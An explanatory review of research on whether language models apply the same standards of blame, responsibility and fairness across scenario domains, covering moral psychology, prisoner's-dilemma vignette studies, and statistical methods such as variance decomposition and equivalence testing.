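# Consistency of Language Models' Judgements of Blame and Responsibility across Scenario Domains

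## Blame, responsibility, fairness and scenario domains

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, who is at fault when something goes wrong. Research on the consistency of these judgements examines whether a model applies the same standard of blame and responsibility in different domains, such as work and home.

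The same broken agreement can appear in very different stories. Two rival firms agree to develop a product together, and one launches its own version and takes the market. A couple agree to marry, and one of them stops answering messages. Two governments pledge to cut emissions, and one pays for the cuts while the other keeps its coal plants running. Two companies promise to share security warnings, and one withholds a warning that would have prevented an attack on the other. In each story, one side keeps its word and loses out because the other does not. Business, relationships, climate and cybersecurity are four *scenario domains*, areas of life that supply a story's setting. *Domain framing* means telling the same underlying case as a story from one domain instead of another. Would a model judge the side that broke its word equally harshly in all four stories? If not, does anything in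 the stories justify the difference?

### Cause, responsibility, blame and fairness

A newspaper can blame the weather for a closed road, meaning only that the weather caused the closure. Brink and Nelkin (2024) accept this use of the word but set it aside, because the blame that interests moral philosophers applies only to responsible agents, whom others may fittingly hold to account.

The psychologist Kelly Shaver, in *The Attribution of Blame* (1985), treated causality, responsibility and blameworthiness as related but distinct. Tomai and Forbus, in *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, a computer model of Shaver's theory, define a cause as one part of a set of circumstances that together were enough to produce the result. The part alone was not enough, and neither was the rest of the set without it, though a quite different set might also have produced the result. The withheld security warning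 fits this definition because silence harms nobody by itself but produces a break-in when combined with an unrepaired flaw and an attacker.

*Responsibility* is how far a person is answerable for an outcome, given their causal role, control, knowledge and duties. *Blame* is how much moral criticism the person deserves after taking excuses and justifications into account. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) test language models on both in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They use the words in nearly these senses and treat responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame.

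Suppose the company kept quiet for two days because an early warning would have leaked to attackers while hospitals were still repairing the same flaw. On the second day, someone breaks into the partner's network. The company knew the risk, chose freely and could have sent the warning, so it is responsible for what happened. Many people would still blame it little or not at all. Shaver calls this a justification, and Tomai and Forbus give the example of shooting someone dead in self-defence. An excuse, on their reading, denies part of the responsibility. If the warning had landed in a spam folder, for example, the company could say that it did not know.

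Blame and responsibility are harder to separate than the example suggests. Guglielmo (2015) reviews the psychological models in *Moral judgment as information processing* and objects that a justification seems to appeal to whether the act was wrong. Shaver already counts an appreciation of wrongness among the elements of responsibility, so a good justification should lower responsibility as well as blame. Guglielmo also finds that researchers have used "responsibility" to mean causation alone, a standing duty (as in "who is responsible for cleaning up?") or blame itself. Any question to a model about who is responsible has the same ambiguity.

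Fairness is about whether an outcome or a way of treating people gives each side what the agreement, or some accepted rule, entitles it to. In the broken agreement that Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, put to several language models, fairness depends on whether both sides honoured the deal or one exploited the other. An outcome can be unfair even if nobody is to blame for it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish evaluating an event against a norm from evaluating a person for their part in it, and they argue that the second requires a justification that the first does not. Someone may call an act wrong and be unable to explain why, but "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" is socially unacceptable. The relevant grounds are facts about the person's part in the event, such as what they caused, intended, knew, owed to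 others and could have prevented. Whether the story involves lovers or firms is not itself one of these grounds, though it may well change what the two owed each other.

### The factors people weigh

In Shaver's account, a person's blame for a bad outcome depends on whether they caused it, foresaw it, intended it, acted under coercion, and could understand that it was wrong. As Tomai and Forbus reconstruct the scheme, responsibility is lowest for someone who should have foreseen the harm they caused but did not. It is higher for someone who foresaw the harm without intending it, higher still for someone who intended it under coercion, and highest for someone who intended it freely. Guglielmo cautions that Shaver meant the scheme to describe how people should assign blame, which is not always how they do. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the scheme as a standard for comparison.

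Weiner (1995), in *Judgments of Responsibility*, argued that people assign responsibility mainly according to control. Observers do not hold a person responsible when the cause is internal but beyond the person's control, such as a heart attack. In an example from Malle and colleagues, people do not blame someone whose obesity comes from an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may do so if a change of diet promised to help. Guglielmo considers "controllable" too broad a category. A murderer and a careless driver could both have acted otherwise, but people judge them very differently.

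Yu and colleagues drew five factors from this literature and from later work on roles and duties. They apply to the withheld warning as follows.

| Factor | What it asks | In the case of the withheld warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person perform the act deliberately? | An employee decided not to send it, as opposed to forgetting |
| Voluntariness | Was the person free of threats, orders and strong pressure? | No superior told the employee to keep quiet |
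| Foreknowledge | Did the person know what could follow, or have reason to? | The employee knew that the partner ran the flawed software |
| Control | Did the person have the practical means to prevent the outcome? | There was time to send the warning, and an address to send it to |
| Obligation | Did the person have a duty to prevent it? | The promise to share warnings created one |

Intention here means intending the act, not the harm. An employee who deliberately files the warning away, expecting no trouble, acts with intention even though nobody wanted a break-in. Shaver and Malle's group often use the word to mean intending the outcome, so a finding about "intention" in one study may not apply to another.

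The factors also do not simply add up. In the path model of blame, an earlier version of which appeared in Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), an observer first notices a norm violation, then asks whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the person acted intentionally, the observer considers their reasons, and blame ranges from minimal to maximal depending on how well those reasons justify the act. If the person did not, the observer instead asks whether they should have prevented the event and whether they could have.

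The early judgement of whether an act was intentional thus determines which later facts matter, and a story's setting could influence that judgement unnoticed. Malle and colleagues remark that some events are so typical that observers fill in the later steps at once. For example, nobody who hears of a school shooting wonders whether it was intentional. Something milder might happen with ordinary stories. If a model treats a firm's defection as strategy and a fiancé's silence as panic, though neither story mentions a motive, it will judge the firm by its reasons and the fiancé by whether he could have prevented the outcome.

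The evidence is strong for some parts of the path model and thin for others. Many studies show that people blame intentional harm more than unintentional harm. Malle and colleagues cite one such study, on imagined breaches of trust between romantic partners, in which blame depended strongly on both intent and whether the partner could have prevented the breach. Far fewer studies test obligation directly, because most experiments use stories in which the duty is beyond question. This gap matters for comparing domains such as marriage and business, because duties are among the things most likely to differ between them.

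The severity of the harm also affects blame. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which the same reckless act drew harsher blame when it happened to cause severe harm. One explanation is that observers infer greater carelessness from a worse result, but they also impose stiffer penalties when the inferred carelessness is equal. A lost fortune and a cancelled wedding may not be equally harmful, so a difference in blame between those two stories may be due entirely to the severity of the harm rather than the domain.

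### Unfairness and anger

Some tests ask a model how the wronged party feels and leave blame to be inferred. They borrow from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation, or *appraisal*, of an event rather than from the event itself. The *accountability appraisal* is the part of this evaluation that assigns responsibility for the outcome to oneself or another. Yeo and Jaidka take from this theory the pattern that people are likely to feel anger when they find a goal blocked, hold someone else responsible and consider the result unfair. Guilt is more likely if they look back on the same loss as their own doing.

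These links are real but modest. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis of 309 studies, found that 75% of the links theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. At that correlation, one measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. According to *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany*, most theories agree that anger involves judging that another person caused harm and is highly responsible for it, but findings on unfairness are more mixed.

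Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues, in *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, came close to asking whether people judge blame consistently across domains. In their first study, 110 Belgian high school students each described unpleasant incidents from three areas of life: work or school, friends or family, and leisure. The researchers asked some students to recall incidents for which someone else was accountable, and others to recall incidents for which nobody else was. Further groups did the same for other appraisals. Anger was associated with another person's accountability and with what the researchers called arrogant entitlement, meaning that a person took something he or she had no right to. Neither was necessary or sufficient for anger. That last result held when the researchers analysed each area of life separately, which is some reason to think that people's anger follows similar rules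 in different settings. However, it is weak evidence that people treat equal cases equally, because the students recalled different incidents for each area and the researchers did not match them, for example by pairing a quarrel at school with an equivalent one at home.

Anger also differs from blame. People get angry at pain and bad weather, as Malle and colleagues point out, and patient people can blame without anger. Anger and blame are connected partly by their effect on conduct. In Weiner's model of helping, people feel anger at someone whose plight had a controllable cause and pity when the cause was uncontrollable, and these feelings shape their willingness to help. Reisenzein (2014) gives the model as an example from Weiner's wider work on emotion, which has probably been tested more extensively than any other cognitive theory of emotion.

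### The prisoner's dilemma

Yeo and Jaidka based their stories on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each is tempted not to, although both do better when both cooperate than when neither does. In the business version, Alex and Peter, the heads of rival firms, can share a venture worth $10 million. They agree to cooperate, and then each decides independently whether to cooperate or compete. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars, Alex's first.

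| | Peter cooperates | Peter competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alex cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Alex competes** | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Peter keeps the agreement, Alex earns 10 by competing and 5 by keeping it too. If Peter competes, Alex earns nothing either way. Alex therefore never earns less by competing and sometimes earns more, and the same holds for Peter. But if both compete for this reason, both earn nothing.

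In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates while the other competes gets less than if both compete, so competing pays more whatever the other player does. In Alex and Peter's game, both of those outcomes pay zero, which makes it a weak form of the dilemma. This difference matters for blame because a player in the textbook game can say he competed to limit his losses from an expected betrayal. Peter cannot, since he would have received nothing either way if Alex had competed. His only financial reason to break the agreement is to take Alex's half.

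Alex earns zero in two of the four cells, one where only Peter broke his word and one where both men did. Since Alex's loss is the same in both, only whether he kept his word can make one result more unfair than the other or shift the responsibility from Peter alone to both men.

### From a story to a judgement

Researchers obtain a judgement by giving a model a *vignette*, a short invented story in which they vary some facts and hold the rest fixed, and then asking a question with a fixed set of answers. Yu and colleagues ask separately how responsible a character is and how much blame the character deserves, and the model must choose no, low, medium or high. Yeo and Jaidka ask the model to answer from one character's perspective, using three-step scales such as not angry, slightly angry and very angry. The model therefore gives its own judgement in the first format but predicts someone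 else's in the second. A model might correctly predict that Alex holds Peter responsible but, if asked directly, divide the responsibility between them.

Researchers can then compare the answers with human ones. Yu and colleagues count how often a model's label exactly matches the human label, and check whether the model ranks the characters within a story in the same order as people do. Both methods measure agreement with humans. Consistency across domains is a different property, and measuring it does not strictly require human answers. Researchers can instead compare a model's own judgements of *matched vignettes*, which are stories from different domains that share the same morally relevant facts.

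A model can judge consistently across domains without agreeing with people. Suppose people assign high blame to the side that broke its word, both in the business story and in the story of the couple. A model that answers "medium" to both is consistent but never agrees with them, while one that answers "high" for the firm and "low" for the fiancé is inconsistent but agrees half the time. If people instead blame the fiancé more than the firm, a model that matches them exactly will be as uneven as they are, and whether that is a fault depends on whether the human difference is justified. A high agreement score cannot show this, because Yu and colleagues explicitly use human judgements to describe how people judge, without assuming that those judgements are rational.

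An overall score can also hide where the errors fall. If a test has equal numbers of stories from four domains and a model disagrees with people on a quarter of them, its errors may be spread evenly or may all be in one domain. If that domain is relationships, a person who consults the model only about relationships could get a judgement at odds with other people's every time.

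## When a difference between domains counts as an inconsistency

A person or model that blames a fiancé more than a firm for breaking the same promise may be applying a double standard, or may have noticed a real difference between an engagement and a contract. Researchers cannot tell which from the gap between two scores, so they need a criterion for distinguishing an inconsistency from a justified difference before they measure.

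### Arguments for and against a single standard

Most people accept that judges should treat like cases alike. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, use this ideal to propose a test for judgements about punishment, which is whether two verdicts that each seem sensible when the cases are judged separately still seem sensible side by side. They expect many pairs to fail, because people compare a case mainly with others of its own kind. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small, for example, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Outrage is relative in the same way, so a dinner guest who insults the hostess may provoke more anger than an official whose misconduct does far more harm.

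Sunstein and colleagues gave 1,035 jury-eligible Texans pairs of cases against companies. In one pair, a child was hospitalised after one company's childproof cap failed, and another company sold repainted cars as new. Each person judged one case alone, then compared it with the other and judged that one too. Judgements shifted when people had to compare different kinds of harm. Scores for a fiancé and a firm could differ in the same way, even if the person or model that gave them would reject the difference on seeing both stories together.

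In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued against a single standard for distributing goods. He held that how a good should be distributed depends on what it means to a society. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified, and ordinary commodities to whoever will pay for them. The argument is about distribution and only partly carries over to blame, but it suggests that spouses, competitors and states can owe each other different things. A husband who hides a large debt from his wife wrongs her, while a firm that hides its debts from a competitor usually does not wrong the competitor. But Walzer also ties punishment to desert, which favours a common standard of blame once it is clear what each party owed.

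Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), denying that morality depends on general principles, a position called particularism. He argues that a fact can be a reason to act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against acting, in another. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but not if someone extracted it by threats. If Dancy is right, intent need not count equally in every domain, and a model that always gave it the same weight would sometimes be wrong. But differences between verdicts would still need a reason. The threat explains why the promise is not a reason to act, and anyone who discounts a promise should be able to point to a fact that similarly explains why.

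Models respond to such details, but not always in the way people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might for their own child. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to choose that option, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, when the story replaced strangers with family, described suffering vividly or spelled out the benefit. In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect, about 12 points, and explicit benefits the smallest, about 8, whereas most of the models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did when the details changed. These results don't settle whether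 a family tie should excuse smuggling, because a survey only measures what people think.

### An experiment on dilemmas in organisations

In the preprint *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, Westover (2026) tested how far contextual details change decisions when the underlying dilemma stays the same. Westover wrote 15 workplace dilemmas, for example about layoffs, and varied four details in each: whether the story named an affected person, how close the affected people were to the decision-maker, how soon the consequences would arrive, and whether the parties had a long relationship. Each detail had two versions, so each dilemma had 16 variants, making 240 stories in all. Three hundred organisational leaders judged 20 stories each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5, all models from 2024 or earlier, judged every story ten times. Westover groups the dilemmas into five "domains", but these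 are moral themes such as honesty and fairness. Every story is about an organisation, so the experiment cannot compare work with home.

The leaders and the models both changed their decisions when details of the story changed. The odds of choosing the option that favoured the affected people were about twice as high when the story named one of them. In one example, 42% chose to protect the jobs of "50 employees", but 67% did so when the story named one of the 50 as Maria Rodriguez, a single mother of three with 12 years at the company. A long relationship raised the odds by 89%, and near consequences by 52%. In a separate comparison by Westover, 38% accepted a harmful option that required acting, while 53% accepted one that only required letting the harm happen.

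Westover notes that a principlist, who wants general principles to apply regardless of who is affected, would see bias in these results, while a particularist may see proper attention to the people involved. Westover concludes that the data "cannot adjudicate" between the two readings. This is correct, because measuring how often people respond to a name cannot establish whether they should.

Some of the disagreement is avoidable, though, because the stories are less alike than Westover intended. The version that names Maria Rodriguez also mentions that three children depend on her, so losing her job may do more harm. Westover counted a company's earlier commitment to make no layoffs as a relationship, but a principlist can agree that breaking a promise matters. Principles can also refer to relationships, as "look after your children" does. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from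 facts that both camps consider relevant.

Westover also tries to divide the variation in decisions into shares, but these figures are not reliable. Arbitrary variation makes up 32–34% of the total according to the abstract of *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, but 62–63% according to its results section. The higher figure for humans comes from subtracting a share of variance, 0.224, from a rate of agreement, 0.845, as if both were parts of one whole. The design as described is also impossible, because each person supposedly saw 20 stories and only one variant of each dilemma, but there were only 15 dilemmas. Westover introduces one account of the calculation for the models with the words "what we likely did". The broad finding that names and omissions affect decisions is believable because it agrees with the earlier psychology that Westover cites, but the percentages should not be used as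 estimates of how inconsistent models are.

### A working test

The following criterion works for both camps: *a difference between domains is a defect when no morally relevant fact, stated or reasonably inferred, explains it.*

The morally relevant facts are the severity of the harm and the usual grounds for blame, such as intent, control and duty. A duty of candour between spouses can explain a difference in judgement between domains, but the word "marriage" alone cannot. Similarly, smoking can be a reason to delay a hip replacement because it raises the risk of complications, and that reason doesn't depend on whether smokers deserve treatment.

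An inference is reasonable if the story supports it. A reader can fairly assume that two firms planning a $10 million venture put something in writing, but assuming that a silent fiancé must have panicked relies on a stereotype.

The fact must also explain both the direction and the size of the difference. Suppose the firms' contract includes a penalty that fully compensates the side that kept its word. That could explain why a model blames the defecting firm less than the fiancé, but not why it blames the firm more. A penalty of only $100 could hardly explain a large gap.

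Principlists and particularists will still disagree about whether some facts justify a difference in blame. If a model blames a person less for harming a stranger than for harming a friend, one critic may see a special duty to friends and another favouritism. Researchers can report such a difference as disputed and call a difference a defect only when neither side can justify it.

A model can also go wrong by giving the same answer to cases that differ. A lifeguard and a passer-by who both watch a swimmer drown do not deserve the same blame, because only the lifeguard had taken on a duty to rescue. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models explained their answers to six moral dilemmas, and the researchers scored each explanation by its stage of moral reasoning. The average score for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28, for one about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. The researchers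 conclude that the models were not adapting their reasoning to the problem. Even if they are right, this does not show that the models' verdicts were too uniform, since a judge can reason in the same style about theft and murder and still punish them very differently.

Some failures may have nothing to do with the domain. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that several models did worse than people when a story mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A model that overlooks a duty in a long story about a data breach, but notices it in a short one about a marriage, may seem to hold companies to a lower standard when it has only missed a relevant fact.

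### What readers assume about unstated facts

If two vignettes are matched, any real difference in blame between them is a defect. Such pairs are hard to write because readers fill in whatever a story leaves out, and they fill it in differently for a marriage and a merger. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in political surveys. Two versions of a story are *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the fact under study. The paper argues that most pairs will fail this condition even with sensible readers, because they expect facts that occur together in the world to occur together in a story. For example, when a survey describes an unnamed country as a democracy, people become more likely to picture it in Europe.

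The researchers tested this with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Only some versions described the country as a democracy. Participants were then asked about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, beliefs about all ten differed between the two groups. Asking people to treat the story as a general case did not help. Adding details about alliances, trade and military strength narrowed the differences on those features and closely related ones, but people still made different assumptions about region, religion and race. The most effective method was to let chance decide whether the country was a democracy. In that version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the country became a dictatorship only if the president died.

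Changing the domain probably alters far more assumptions than the word "democracy" does. A business story suggests written terms, legal advice, and rivals who expect each other to act in their own interest. An engagement suggests years of trust and plans that are hard to undo. In a climate story, a government may have to answer to voters who never supported the pledge. These details affect what the parties owed, foresaw or could control. A model that blames the fiancé more than the firm could therefore be applying one standard to two sets of assumed facts.

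Researchers can state more of the facts, for instance that both sides signed an agreement and that neither could recover the loss in court. But Dafoe and colleagues warn that adding details makes a story less plausible. An engaged couple with a signed contract and $10 million at stake is not an ordinary couple, and readers will wonder why they needed the contract. Having chance decide the domain within the story is not much help, since no lottery determines whether a promise is between lovers or companies. Dafoe and colleagues had the same problem with race, because no plausible accident could assign a race to a person in a story.

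After a model has judged a story, researchers can ask it about the background it assumed, such as whether the two sides had a written agreement, how long they had known each other, and whether the injured side could get its money back. If the answers differ between domains, the assumed facts may explain the gap in blame. If they are the same, the gap is more likely to be a defect. This check is not conclusive, because the model's later answers may not reflect what influenced its original judgement.

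There is some evidence that models fill such gaps from background associations. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), models rated how acceptable an action was in stories written in nine languages. The ratings varied more across languages when a story left it unclear whether an institution would fail than when the failure was explicit. When it was explicit, the ratings varied no more than in personal dilemmas that involved no institution. The study compared languages, not domains, but it suggests that stating a fact can remove a difference that might otherwise look like one in moral standards.

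### Differences in level, weights and order

Suppose a model reads two matched stories in each of four domains, one about an intended harm and one about an accidental harm, and scores the blame in each story from 0 to 100. The scores in this table are invented.

| Domain | Intended harm | Accidental harm | Average | Extra blame for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 80 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| Relationships | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
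| Climate | 60 | 50 | 55 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity | 50 | 60 | 55 | −10 |

The relationships domain differs from business by a *level shift*. Both scores are 10 points higher, but intent adds 50 points in each domain. Climate shows a *change of weights*, because intent adds only 10 points there. Cybersecurity shows a *change of order* from business, because the person who caused harm by accident gets more blame than the one who meant to.

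Relationships are the only domain where the model treats intent as it does in business. A researcher who compared only averages would miss this, because business, climate and cybersecurity all average 55, which makes relationships look like the exception.

A level shift is also the difference most likely to come from how a model uses the scale. Sunstein and colleagues describe experiments in which people choose their own numbers for the strength of a sensation. One person may rate two lights 10 and 2 while another rates them 40 and 8, even though both see the first as five times as bright. Similarly, if "90" means "very bad for a partner" in one domain and "80" means "very bad for a company" in the other, the 10-point gap may not reflect a harsher standard. A change of weights can also be an artefact of the scale, because a model that already gives an accident 85 out of 100 can add at most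 15 points for intent. A change of order is harder to attribute to the scale, because stretching or shifting it doesn't change which case is rated higher.

A level shift may do no harm when the scores are used only to judge which of two people is more at fault, since both scores move together. It matters more to a manager who plans to dismiss anyone with a score above 85. A change of order can make the wrong person appear more at fault.

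### Separating the sources of variation

A simple statistical model divides each score into parts:

**score = mean + case structure + domain + structure-by-domain + wording + residual**

In the invented table, the overall mean is 57.5. Intended harms average 70 and accidental ones 45, so the *case structure*, here intent or accident, raises or lowers a score by 12.5 points. The *domain* term is the difference between a domain's average and the overall mean, which is −2.5 points for business. Adding these terms to the overall mean gives 57.5 + 12.5 − 2.5 = 67.5 for an intended harm in business. The actual score in the table is 80. The extra 12.5 points are the *structure-by-domain* term, which reflects that intent affects scores more in business than it does on average.

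*Baseline variation* combines *wording*, the variation from one paraphrase to another, and the *residual*, the variation that remains when the model is given exactly the same text again. The residual depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In Westover's experiment, the models' overall variation score rose from 0.26 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.49 at a temperature of 1.0, so a researcher can make the same model look more or less erratic by changing the temperature.

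The variance of a term is the average of its squared values. For the domain term, three values of −2.5 and one of 7.5 give (6.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 56.25) ÷ 4 = 18.75. The wording and residual variances below are also invented.

| Term | Variance | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Case structure | 156.25 | The model responds strongly to the facts that the researcher varied |
| Domain | 18.75 | Some domains get harsher scores throughout |
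| Structure-by-domain | 168.75 | The same fact counts differently in different domains |
| Wording | 20 | Paraphrases change the score |
| Residual | 50 | The score changes when nothing in the text does |

One possible *consistency ratio* is the case-structure variance divided by the sum of the first three variances. A ratio of 1 would mean the domain made no difference. Here the ratio is 156.25 ÷ 343.75, or about 0.45, so less than half of the variation beyond the baseline comes from the facts of the case alone. For business and relationships alone, it is 625 ÷ 650, or about 0.96.

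Justified differences lower the ratio as much as defects do, so it is only as reliable as the matching of the stories. The ratio also rises when the researcher picks more extreme cases. A set of stories about murders and trivial accidents would make almost any model look consistent, so researchers should only use the ratio to compare models that have judged the same stories. A model that gives every story a 50 is useless as a judge, but its ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The structure-by-domain variance combines changes of weights with changes of order, and researchers can only tell them apart by looking at the scores themselves.

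### Why a non-significant difference does not prove consistency

Noisy data can hide a domain effect, so a statistically non-significant result is not enough to show that a model is consistent, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion from it.

Suppose a researcher collects one answer to each story and gets the scores in the table. With a baseline variance of 20 + 50 = 70, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap between relationships and business runs from about −6 to 26. It includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but it also includes a difference of 25 points. Now suppose the researcher writes five paraphrases of each story, runs each one ten times, and gets the same averages. The baseline variance of each story's average falls to 20 ÷ 5 + 50 ÷ 50 = 5, and the interval narrows to about 6 to 14, so the same 10-point gap is now significant. Sauter and Schirmer similarly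 average 60 answers for each version of a dilemma, using three question formats, two answer orders and ten repetitions.

To show that two domains get the same treatment, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference of +5 or more and the other to rule out −5 or less. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. Business and climate have the same average in the table. With 50 answers to each story, the interval for their difference runs from about −3.7 to 3.7, so the two domains pass. With one answer to each story, it runs from about −14 to 14, so the result is inconclusive even though the observed difference is zero.

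Passing this test shows only that business and climate scenarios get similar average scores. Intent still adds 50 points to the score in one domain and 10 in the other, so a claim of consistency needs a separate equivalence test, with its own margin, for the effect of each important fact.

Westover infers from non-significant tests, all with p-values above .20, that people and models respond to the varied details in similar ways. Non-significance does not establish similarity, although the estimates are close, with odds ratios for long relationships of 1.93 for people and 1.84 for models. For overall variation, Westover does test equivalence. People scored 0.42 and the models about 0.41, and the 90% interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04, is well inside the margin of ±0.10. However, Westover chose the models' temperature, 0.7, after seeing that it produced human-like variation. At a temperature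 of 0.3, the models scored 0.26, which differs from the human score by 0.16 and is outside the margin.

More runs also cannot make up for too few stories. Fifty answers about one broken engagement give a precise estimate for that story, but another story about a couple may produce a different result. A claim about relationships in general needs many stories about relationships, each with a matched counterpart in the other domains.

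## One broken agreement in five settings, from business to cybersecurity

Yeo and Jaidka studied whether models can reason about other people's emotions, using the same broken agreement in five settings: a game show, a business deal, a relationship, a climate story and a cybersecurity story. The design seems suited to comparing domains, but they never compared one setting with another. Their results show how four models used information about fairness and accountability, but not whether the models used it the same way in every setting.

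### Predicting a character's feelings

In the *forward task*, a model reads what happened and predicts how one character feels about it. This task uses only three of the settings: the business deal between Alex and Peter, a game show, and a relationship story. In the game show, John and Bill promise each other to split a $10,000 prize, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal it. In the relationship story, Kelvin and Brenda agree to commit "and hopefully get married", and then each either commits or ghosts the other (breaks off contact without explanation).

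Every story has four possible outcomes, because each character can keep or break the agreement. Yeo and Jaidka then added zero to two sentences about what the main character thinks. A fairness sentence calls the outcome fair or unfair, and an accountability sentence names the character himself, the other person or both as responsible. Either sentence can be left out. GPT-4 wrote three rewordings of each version, which makes 3 settings × 4 outcomes × 3 fairness options × 4 accountability options × 3 rewordings = 432 vignettes.

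In one vignette, Alex cooperates, Peter competes, and Alex thinks the outcome is unfair and that Peter is mainly responsible. The model answers 11 questions from Alex's perspective. It picks which of six emotions he most likely feels (happiness, regret, disappointment, relief, anger or pride) and rates the strength of each. It also rates how responsible Alex considers himself and Peter, whether he finds the outcome fair, and whether it met his goals.

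The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini. All are small and far behind current models. Gemma's choice of emotion matched appraisal theory in 57.9% of vignettes, o3-mini's in 55.6%, Mistral's in 54.0% and Llama's in 52.0%. Random guessing among six emotions would match 16.7% of the time.

That comparison flatters the models if a vignette can have more than one right answer. Yeo and Jaidka list the emotions that theory predicts for each outcome:

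| Outcome for the main character | Predicted emotions |
|---|---|
| Both kept the agreement | Joy, regret, relief |
| Only the other broke it | Anger, disappointment, regret |
| Only he broke it | Joy, pride |
| Both broke it | Disappointment |

If any listed emotion counted as correct, random guessing would succeed 37.5% of the time. A model could get a perfect score by answering "happy" whenever the other character kept the agreement and "disappointed" whenever they broke it. The fairness and accountability sentences might narrow each list to a single emotion, which would bring the success rate of random guessing back to 16.7%, but Yeo and Jaidka give no rule for narrowing the lists.

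The ranking of the models means little either. Gemma beat o3-mini by 2.3 percentage points, or about ten vignettes out of 432. Yeo and Jaidka suggest that this is because o3-mini's training concentrated on logic and mathematics, but the gap could easily be chance.

### Fairness and accountability in the anger ratings

The models gave higher anger ratings when the main character had kept the agreement and the other character had broken it. The fairness sentence also had a strong effect, though how strong depended on the outcome. Some models, especially Gemma, predicted high anger whenever the character thought the outcome was unfair, regardless of what had happened.

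This includes vignettes in which Alex breaks the agreement, takes the whole $10 million and thinks the outcome is unfair. He presumably means unfair to Peter, so regret would make more sense than anger. Gemma seems to have linked the word "unfair" with anger regardless of who was treated unfairly. Yeo and Jaidka call this a heuristic shortcut.

The accountability sentence hardly affected the anger ratings. Yeo and Jaidka expected the betrayed character to be angriest when he held the other person mainly responsible, but the ratings did not show this. When asked, the models correctly identified whom the character held responsible, but they did not use this information to predict his anger.

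The models' small response to sentences assigning blame may be partly justified. When Peter alone breaks the agreement, the story already makes clear who caused Alex's loss, so a sentence blaming Peter adds little. A model that already answers "very angry" also cannot give a higher rating. But a sentence in which Alex blames himself should still lower his anger, and it apparently did not lower it much.

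The conclusion that models neglect the accountability sentence is also stronger than the statistics support. Yeo and Jaidka report no significant three-way interaction between outcome, fairness and accountability, which means only that they did not detect an effect of the accountability sentence on how outcome and fairness combine. They report no separate test of that sentence and base their conclusion mainly on plots of average anger.

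### Why the results do not compare the settings

Yeo and Jaidka used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of ratings with the variation within each group. They report the three-way interaction as F(18, 384). The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, and readers can use them to work out which groups the test compared.

The second number, 384, is the number of vignettes minus the number of groups, so the 432 vignettes formed 48 groups. This matches the 48 possible combinations of four outcomes, three fairness lines and four accountability lines. The first number, 18, also matches, since an interaction between factors with four, three and four levels has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 degrees of freedom. Setting was therefore not a factor in the test. Each group held nine vignettes, three rewordings from each of three settings, and the test treated all nine as repetitions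 of the same case.

Including the setting would have produced 144 groups and left 288 residual degrees of freedom. The published tests left it out, so they would not show whether a model judged Brenda much more harshly than Peter. Pooling the settings also counts any difference between them as noise, which makes other effects harder to detect. This could be one reason accountability seemed to have so little effect.

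Most of the vignettes cannot show a model's own view of responsibility. If the story says that Alex holds Peter responsible, a model that answers "very responsible" is only repeating what it read. The accountability sentence is missing from 108 vignettes, but in 72 of those the fairness sentence still hints at the answer. The model has to judge fairness and responsibility from the events alone in only 36 vignettes, which leave out both sentences.

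### A re-analysis that would answer the question

The dataset is public, so a researcher could run those 36 vignettes, 12 per setting and three for each outcome, on current models and compare the settings. The most useful ratings are of the other character's responsibility when he or she alone broke the agreement. If Brenda is rated higher than Peter and Bill in that outcome and every other, the relationship story has a level shift. A change of weights would appear if the rating fell by different amounts between settings when the main character also broke his word.

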